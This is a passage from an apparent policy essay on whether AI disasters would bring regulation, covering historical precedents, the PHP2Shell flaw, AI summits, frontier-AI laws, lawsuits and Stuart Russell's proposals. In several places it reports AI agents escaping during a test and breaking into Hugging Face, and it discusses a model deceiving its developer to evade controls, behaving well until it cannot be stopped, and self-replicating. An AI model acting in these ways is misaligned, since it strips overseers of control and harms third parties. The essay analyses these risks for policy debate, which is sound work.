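Engineers acted sooner than diplomats, giving the other reactors of the Chernobyl type richer fuel, more neutron-absorbing material, and faster control rods. Soviet engineers had noticed at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 that the original rods could briefly raise the reactor's power as they went in, but had not fixed the flaw. The last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000. Italy went further and closed all its reactors after referendums in 1987, but a country that gave up AI in the same way would still be exposed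 to other countries' AI.

If governments responded to an AI disaster on the same timetable, they would agree within months to warn one another about accidents, and after eight years to discuss safety. The White House already plans a hotline with China for AI incidents, so some of the warning system may not need a disaster. The agreement to discuss safety would probably come too late, given how quickly AI was improving in 2026.

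Regulating nuclear weapons took longer still. In *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*, Al-Sibai quotes Eric Schmidt's observation that it took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to reach a treaty on test bans. The treaty came in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear after that near miss may have done more to bring it about than the memory of the 1945 bombings.

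### Why some disasters bring laws

The case of the drug thalidomide best supports the company head's view. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it, so only about 17 American children were affected, mostly through samples the manufacturer had given to doctors. The Washington Post published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. Congress then passed a drug law with no votes against it, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

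The law was strong. Before it, a company could sell a new drug if the agency failed to object within a set period. Afterwards, the company had to wait for approval and provide "substantial evidence" from proper trials that the drug worked. Russell wants AI developers to face a similar burden of proof.

But West Germany, which had the most victims, did not pass a comparable law until 1976, so the size of the disaster cannot explain why the Americans acted first. The Americans already had a bill when the news broke. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his proposals were stuck in Congress.

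A disaster does not always lead to a new law, even when a bill is ready. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The cause of the deaths was clear, and two senators proposed extending background checks on gun buyers, which most Americans supported. The proposal won 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, but it needed 60. Congress passed no major gun law until June 2022, after another school shooting. Opponents of the proposal were well organised, and gun owners who disliked it were more likely to vote on the issue than the larger number of people who mildly approved.

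Political scientists call such disasters "focusing events". Thomas Birkland, who studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that politicians and the public learn about at almost the same time. They move an issue up the agenda, but what happens next depends largely on who is organised to use the opportunity. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass a law on oil spills that it had been arguing about since the 1970s. John Kingdon had explained this pattern in 1984 by arguing that major changes happen when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together, and of these three a disaster reliably supplies only the problem.

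Thalidomide led to stricter drug laws, but Congress did not tighten gun laws after the Sandy Hook shooting. The politics of AI resemble each case in some ways. Technology companies spend heavily on lobbying, but they are more divided than the gun lobby was, since several company heads have publicly asked for a slower pace. A disaster might weaken those who still object to slowing down.

However, the cause of a disaster might be hard to establish. US regulators took almost five months to publish their main report on the 2010 flash crash, and prosecutors did not charge a trader with contributing to it until 2015. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. If AI helped cause a crash or a pandemic, its developer could plausibly blame somebody else for months, while public attention moved on.

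### PHP2Shell

An emergency in October 2026 provided a small test of all this. Researchers had found two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 per cent of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an attacker could use them to take control of a server without logging in. The flaws had gone unnoticed for years. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a key part in identifying the problem.

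The PHP developers released fixes on Wednesday 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. The same article reports that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Eadicicco and Ziady (2026), in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*, describe governments and companies around the world racing to install the fixes.

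At first, the attacks mostly failed. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan told reporters that they knew of no successful break-in, and a vice-president of the German cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to be much faster. But one security researcher's team built a working attack in less than a day. By 30 October the US cyber agency was warning that hackers were exploiting the flaws, according to International Business Times' *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch* (2026).

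The main harm was disruption, much of it from deliberate shutdowns. Popular AI points out that these were precautions and did not show that anyone had broken into the sites. Daly (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Surge Forces PHP Outages, Business Delays*, adds that AI was finding flaws faster than the people who maintain and catalogue open-source software could handle them. Such disruption costs thousands of organisations lost business and overtime at once, but it produces no victims whose photographs appear in newspapers.

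No new law on AI appears to have followed by early December. Only about six weeks had passed, half the time Congress needed in 1962, so a law could still come. But the discussion was not moving toward one. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. People who prevent a disaster often face this question, because nobody sees the harm they prevented.

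PHP2Shell also lacked most of what helped Kefauver. It was hard to blame on AI, since people had written the faulty code and AI also helped defenders test the repairs. It also didn't point to an obvious rule, since restricting access to models that find flaws would have hindered the researchers who reported these ones. It is therefore weak evidence about how governments would respond to mass deaths, but better evidence about how they respond to near misses. It suggests that a frightening week in which little visibly goes wrong will not bring the regulation the company head has in mind.

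The attack on Hugging Face a few months earlier was a clearer case, because AI agents had undoubtedly carried it out. It alarmed Amodei, but it killed nobody, and most people have never used Hugging Face.

### Surviving the first disaster

The company head's hope also requires that the first serious disaster be survivable. Suppose nine out of ten serious AI disasters are, and each survivable one has an even chance of making governments regulate effectively. If governments don't, the race continues until the next disaster. Each disaster then has a 45 per cent chance of bringing regulation and a 10 per cent chance of being unsurvivable, so the chance that regulation comes first is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82 per cent. That leaves an 18 per cent chance that an unsurvivable disaster comes first, slightly more than the 17 per cent chance of dying in one turn at Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

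If only one survivable disaster in five brought effective regulation, the chance of regulation coming before an unsurvivable disaster would fall to 64 per cent. If half of survivable disasters brought regulation, but only half of all disasters were survivable, it would be 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the "best case" depends on governments regulating after the first disaster rather than a later one.

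People disagree about whether early disasters would be survivable. The Hugging Face agents were clumsy enough for people to catch them, which supports the hope that weaker systems will fail visibly before stronger ones fail catastrophically. But a more capable system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, so small failures could become rarer as the danger grew.

### When the response makes things worse

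A disaster can also lead governments to do the wrong thing. Soviet officials responded to Chernobyl with secrecy, and AI companies would have commercial reasons to do the same, and legal ones if they feared liability. A disaster could also lead to military competition. After Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb within four years. A government that blamed a rival's AI for a disaster might speed up its own programme. The anthrax letters had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist had sent them, yet the US government's response put many more people to work with dangerous germs.

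A strong law passed in a panic can still be a bad law. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. The government later relied on it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, which an appeals court ruled in 2015 the act had never authorised. An emergency AI law could give officials broad powers of surveillance while doing little about the training of dangerous models.

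The claim that only a disaster will work is too strong. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, before anyone could identify a person the hole had killed. Those governments had advantages that AI regulators lack, including a small number of manufacturers that expected to sell substitutes. The European Union also passed its AI Act in 2024 without a disaster, though the company head would presumably say the Act is not effective enough to count.

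Choosing to wait for a disaster could, by Russell's estimate, kill thousands or millions of people. That choice is particularly odd for someone who runs an AI company, because he is helping to create the danger and could use his influence to support a law now. Even a politician who agreed with him that no regulation can pass before a disaster would have good reason to draft the law beforehand. Kefauver, for example, introduced his drug bill in April 1961, seven months before the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide.

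## What governments have done about the risk

By December 2026, governments had held four summits on AI, the European Union and China had rules in force, and three American states had passed laws aimed at the most capable models, so a government that wanted to regulate frontier companies had examples to work from. Russell, however, had told AFP in February that governments were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty".

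### The duty to protect

Just after the New Delhi summit, Russell came closest to stating that governments have a duty to protect their people. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him hoping for "binding international agreements whereby governments ensure the safety of their peoples". In his roulette image, the danger also comes from other people. Nobody can opt out of the danger from a neighbour's explosives factory, so someone with authority over the neighbour has to act. Thomas Hobbes thought such protection was the main reason for having a state.

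The European Court of Human Rights made the duty more precise in 2004, when it ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life. In 1993 methane had exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts warned the authorities that it might. The court found that officials knew or should have known of the danger and had not done what was necessary to protect the people living beside the tip. It added that states must regulate dangerous activities in advance, including how they license and supervise them. A government therefore fails in this duty if it has good reason to know of a serious danger and the power to reduce it, but does not take reasonable steps, and not merely because people die.

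A rubbish tip is a local and well-understood danger, but the court has since applied similar reasoning to climate change. In 2024 it ruled that Switzerland had done too little about emissions, and rejected the argument that such a small country makes no difference. It criticised Switzerland partly for not putting a number on the emissions it would allow. Russell's demand that governments state the highest risk they will accept therefore has some precedent.

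By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. In the country where most frontier AI companies are based, Russell's charge is therefore moral and political, and courts are unlikely to enforce it.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Governments publicly acknowledged the risk in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union declared at Bletchley Park that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States, China and India signed the declaration. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, Britain set up an institute to do the testing, and Bengio began work on an international scientific report about the risks.

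The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the strongest promise of the series. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, said they would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is close to what Russell wants, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company that ignored them.

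The Paris summit of February 2025 paid less attention to catastrophe. The Paris declaration called for safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI and had 61 signatories, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

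### What New Delhi produced

The New Delhi declaration won far more signatures than the Paris one, largely because its demands were so modest. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 signatory countries when the organisers released the declaration on Saturday 21 February. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published a list of 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The United States and Britain signed this time, and so did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

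The declaration addresses the dangers of AI in a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The section calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". It also welcomes the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests and good practice. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". It does not mention the possibility of catastrophe, although some of its signatories had signed a 2023 statement that used the word "catastrophic".

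The companies made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effect on jobs, and they would test those systems better in languages that developers have neglected. Both promises are useful, but they have little to do with losing control of AI and are weaker than what companies had promised in Seoul. Russell still told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all".

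India wanted to spread AI. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described AI mainly as something to deploy at scale and make accessible to everyone. He also spoke of "placing human safety and dignity at the heart of AI", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips.

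The American delegation opposed international control outright. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and urged other countries to build their own AI systems on American technology. The United States could sign the declaration without contradicting him because nothing in it was binding. China also signed, but it sent no top officials to the summit, which fell during the Lunar New Year holiday.

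The smaller powers worried mostly about depending on foreign AI. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, feared that a foreign supplier would switch AI off, and argued that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Russell has a different fear, that nobody will be able to switch AI off. Bengio told Nolan that countries without a trustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B" to keep two hegemons from controlling the world. A country that follows this advice will want more AI of its own, which could add competitors to the race Russell wants to slow.

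### Did the summit neglect safety?

Many of those who came to New Delhi to discuss catastrophic risk thought so, including Hodes, the AI Safety Connect co-founder who complained about the summits' titles. The main summit had no formal track on safety, and some participants found that panellists who were vague on stage admitted in private that they were much more worried. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed dangers such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these dangers did not make it into the official outcome.

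Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted this during the summit. It reported that Indian officials expected 250,000 people, and it argued that the event had too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement. AI Safety Connect Day, where catastrophe was a main topic, drew about 250 people. Chatham House preferred small meetings of experts, such as Russell's conference in Paris the following week. But participants at AI Safety Connect, also a small meeting, complained that a workshop on unacceptable risks had set the bar too low and had not explained how anyone would enforce a limit.

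Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects the criticism. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, he says that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with access, safety, collaboration across borders and related matters. That figure is weak evidence because it does not separate safety from the other subjects. His description of the group's work is better evidence. He says that Brazil and Japan were co-chairs, no company took part, and 22 countries endorsed the group's guidance note on the issues a national AI policy should cover. The Trusted AI Commons is meant for places that lack the data and tools to test whether a system works safely for their own people.

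These are real safety problems. A medical chatbot that works well in English and badly in Tamil could kill people long before anyone builds superintelligence, and a government has a duty to prevent that too. But the working group's products put little pressure on frontier companies. Ravindran says that the Commons did not receive enough money to develop its own tests, that the group kept the companies' commitments "lightweight", and that two companies declined to sign even those. He also says that almost none of the countries that supported the guidance note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. This suggests that the weak text reflected what governments wanted and was not simply the hosts' fault.

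Ravindran also thinks it would be wrong to open a conversation in the Global South with a "0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". That figure, one in a million, was probably not a careful estimate. If it were the total risk over a century, it would just meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, and India's priorities would be entirely reasonable. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a figure 30,000 times higher, and the median superforecaster gave one 3,800 times higher. If Russell and Ravindran disagree this much about the risk, they could disagree about New Delhi even while agreeing completely about what a state owes its people.

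### What the law requires

Several governments have adopted stricter rules at home than they were willing to agree to internationally. The table lists the main rules that bind frontier companies or soon will.

| Rule | When it applies | What frontier companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission of very large models, test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
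| China's measures on generative AI | Since August 2023 | Assess a service's security and file it with the regulator before offering it to the public |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
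| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

None of them sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and none requires a company to get approval before training a model. In most countries, a company needs far more permission to build a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug than to train a system that its own staff think might cause human extinction.

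The European law is the strongest of the five. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can fine the developer of such a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A code of practice explains how to comply. Every signatory has to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also state what level of risk they consider acceptable, so the EU asks for the kind of limit Russell has in mind but lets the companies choose it. Most of the leading companies signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

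In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the new date is August 2028. The delays, which critics of the EU often call a retreat, do not affect the obligations of developers of the largest models.

China comes closest to setting a numerical limit, but its limit applies to chatbots' answers rather than to loss of control. Under its technical standard for generative AI, developers test a chatbot with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination to subversion of the state. The chatbot should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. Regulators could presumably set a similar pass mark for attempts to evade shutdown. However, China's measures on generative AI exempt systems that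 a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they would not stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model for its own research. A government framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is not binding.

California's law explicitly covers loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and the causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A law limited to products on sale would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were working on one of OpenAI's own tests.

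Even so, the attack may not count as a critical incident under California's law, the first in America written for such events. In that case, the law's reporting rule would not cover the largest escape of AI agents on record. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which this one did not. The attack could also count if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but whether it meets that test is open to dispute.

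New York gives companies less time to report incidents, 72 hours, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature's original bill, sponsored by Alex Bores, would also have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text closer to California's and removed this ban, which was the only clause in any of the three state laws that would have let a regulator block a release.

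Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A published framework is only as good as the company's honesty about following it, so the audits may prove more valuable than anything in the other two states' laws.

The fines are small. California's maximum, also $1 million per violation, is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the full law starts to apply, and about 1/81,000 of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The laws work mainly by making companies state publicly what they will do, so that regulators, journalists and employees can hold them to it. California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, which makes the kind of promise companies made in Seoul legally binding. A company can still rewrite its framework, provided it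 publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

"Total dereliction" is therefore unfair to the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. They have taken real steps, though none would stop a company from going ahead with a model it considered very dangerous.

### The US federal government

The US federal government has more power over frontier AI companies than any other government and has used little of it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California had the most to lose, having passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

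An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because federal law overrides state law only when Congress has passed a statute that does so or has given an agency the power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, relies on this principle in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. Congress has been reluctant to help the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

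In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft bill that would create a federal AI framework and suspend some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported the same month that states were still legislating on AI.

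Trump's position shifted a little. On 2 June he signed an order on frontier models, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical one in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies can refuse. The order expressly disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance (Alston & Bird, 2026, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

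A month is long enough to find many dangerous abilities. But the check comes after training, when the company has already spent the money and may have been using the model internally for some time. If the danger is that a model escapes during testing, a check before release comes too late. In October, the Federation of American Scientists made a related complaint in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that nobody should accept what AI systems produce on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

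When several company heads called for a slower pace in September, the administration dismissed them. Trump had already said that week that he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). On 14 September he called the concerns a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and claimed that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing harmful things.

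*JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Vance as saying, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." He said the administration took AI's risks seriously and wanted intelligent regulation. But he found it odd that so many companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Sacks had the same suspicion. It is reasonable, but it is a poor reason for a voluntary system, in which the same companies supervise themselves. It is a reason for officials to write the rules instead, with advice from people who do not work for the companies. Trump accepts that somebody has to restrain the companies, and so accepts something like Russell's duty, but he offers his own judgement as the means. Nobody can audit that judgement, and his successor may not share it.

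Congress also stalled on AI safeguards in September, when some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed them, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that members of Congress were more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do so quickly.

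The elections on 3 November improved the chances of a law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and incoming committee chairs promised investigations of AI companies. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their decision, though they may have been concerned about data centres' electricity and water use, which many Americans object to, rather than extinction. The new majority will also have trouble overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

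Russell's charge fits the US federal government better than any other. It signed the Bletchley declaration, has jurisdiction over the AI companies, and has spent much of the past year trying to stop states from regulating them.

### Asking the courts instead

Some Americans have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress to act. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint quotes Amodei and Musk on the dangers of AI, using the company heads' own warnings as evidence against them.

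The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices, including building AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community, such as river pollution.

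Under the Unfair Competition Law, plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI threatens to cause. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the case may get a hearing on its merits. Winning would be harder, because a judge would have to use a general statute to halt much of the world's most valuable industry, mainly over a harm that has not yet happened. The state's own law on frontier models also allows development to continue. No court had ruled by mid-November.

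State governments are making narrower demands. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October. They want an order forbidding it to build self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. In response to Florida's request, OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training its most capable models and said that any policy should apply to the whole industry.

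OpenAI has a point that an order against one company would leave its rivals free to overtake it. And if nobody knows how to ensure that a self-improving model shares human values, the states' condition amounts to a ban.

### Why governments hold back

Governments have reasons for restraint in regulating AI, and some are good. The June order credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the administration fears that strict rules would let China catch up. This argument is stronger against a law that binds only American companies for years than against a short delay or a rule that other countries also adopt. It barely applies to audits or incident reports, which take little time.

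India and many poorer countries have a different reason. Ravindran says that AI could improve basic health care, education and public services for people who now have little access to them, and that regulation should not stifle its adoption. Delay would also harm people, and a government that ignored them would be neglecting its duty too. But the systems a rural clinic needs already exist or nearly do, and most of what India wants is compatible with strict limits on superintelligence. The exception is that today's frontier models tend to become next year's cheap ones, so a slowdown at the frontier would eventually affect clinics.

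Officials also worry about writing bad rules. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. A numerical limit on extinction risk would face the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can yet measure that risk. This justifies caution about the details of a law but not a delay in building expertise, because a government that employs nobody capable of testing a frontier model will be no better informed in five years.

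The excuse is strongest for countries that have no frontier AI companies. Singapore cannot license a laboratory in San Francisco, and Josephine Teo said as much to Russell's panel. The European court told Switzerland that a small contribution still counts, but that answer does not quite apply to a country that contributes nothing to the danger. Such a country can still regulate what companies sell to its citizens, as the EU does, and it can press for a treaty. The 90 countries that endorsed a text in New Delhi could have used it to call for a treaty together, but it does not mention one.

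## How governments could apply the brakes

Russell wants governments to make companies show that the most capable AI systems are safe before anyone uses them, as they do with reactors, aeroplanes and medicines. He has described parts of this plan on several occasions since 2023. Taken together, they would have the state first set the highest acceptable risk for each kind of harm. The developer would then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system's risks are below those limits. A regulator would check the argument, and the company could not release the system if the argument failed.

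### Approval before release

The central principle, which Russell gave a US Senate forum in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), is that a company should have to satisfy a regulator, with rigorous evidence, that a system is safe before releasing it. The American and European laws now in force mostly let a company release a model as long as it publishes and reports certain information. The two approaches differ most when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, because Russell's rule would make the company wait where those laws let it go ahead.

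The acceptable level would depend on the harm. According to Stellar Moments, Russell suggested in the online IASEAI session of 29 January 2026 that a system might be allowed to impersonate a human once a month, while the limit for extinction should be about one in 100 million per year. He told a German newspaper, in an interview printed the same day, that the acceptable level for extinction was probably zero. No engineer can demonstrate a risk of zero, so one in 100 million is a better basis for a law. He also told the newspaper that a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. A duty to publish a safety framework fails that test, because a company can obey it fully and still build something dangerous.

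The simplest evidence for a safety case comes from testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a chatbot misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in a million would therefore take three million clean tests, which is feasible. Russell's limit on impersonation could be far stricter. If it means less than one failure a month across a whole service that holds a billion conversations a day, the developer would need 90 billion clean tests. Showing that the annual risk of extinction is below one in 100 million would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. At that level, a developer has to argue from how the system works, as reactor designers do, but nobody can yet do this for a language model.

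The regulator must also be able to judge the argument. Russell's example is the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. He said Boeing had bypassed certification and that the affair cost about $80 billion. The US aviation regulator did certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the software that pushed the nose down. This makes the example more worrying for Russell's plan, because an AI regulator would start with much less expertise than the aviation regulator had.

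Russell also wants developers to pay for the harm they cause, and said that Berkeley's economists consider liability "probably the most powerful lever". A company that people can sue needs insurance, and its insurer will demand safety measures. He pointed out that insurers created Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical products, after early home wiring caused fires. Liability could work well for fraud or faulty medical advice, but it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all for extinction, because no one would survive to sue.

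### Red lines

A red line is a behaviour that the law forbids outright. Russell told the Senate forum that requiring systems to be "safe" was too general and ill-defined, and that regulators could start by demanding proof that a system would not do certain obviously unacceptable things. His examples in 2023 were copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. In January 2026 they were copying itself without human permission, advising terrorists on biological weapons and pretending to be human.

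The red line on self-replication is the most relevant to loss of control, since switching off one computer achieves little if the system is already running on others. The line on biological weapons concerns misuse by people. The line on impersonation protects people's ability to judge how far to trust what they are told, and would also make it harder for an AI agent to recruit human helpers.

Red lines are easier to enforce than a general duty of safety because a court only has to establish what the system did, not decide what a careful developer would have done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another company's computers, which was on Russell's 2023 list of red lines. Under his rule, that alone would have been grounds for terminating the system and perhaps fining OpenAI. California's law leaves room to argue about whether the attack was a critical incident.

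It is much harder to prove in advance that a system will never cross a line. A developer would have to show that no request, however worded and in any language, could get a model to help with a weapon. Some lines are also unclear. A biology teacher and a terrorist may ask the same question about viruses, and a company might give an agent such broad permission to start copies of itself that requiring permission would mean little. Russell calls red lines necessary but not sufficient for safety. He values them partly because they would force developers to learn how to make their systems predictable.

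On 18 February, AI Safety Connect held a workshop on red lines in New Delhi, with officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore and a member of the European Parliament. It built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 100 prominent people asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable lines during 2026. IT for Change's *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* (2026) says that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, organised a panel the same day at the main summit on how countries could enforce such lines together. Officials compared their positions at the workshop, but no agreement appears to have followed by early December.

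Governments would probably find it easiest to agree about weapons. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes how the Frontier Model Forum was working with members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on thresholds of unacceptable risk, with an emphasis on biological and cybersecurity hazards. Companies and governments already recognise these dangers from other technologies, unlike the danger of a system that copies itself.

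### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Russell has supported a stricter rule for superintelligence. The statement he signed in October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October.

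The signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Others include Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Digital Watch reports that by February Tallinn was citing 130,000 signatures as evidence that a prohibition was politically possible.

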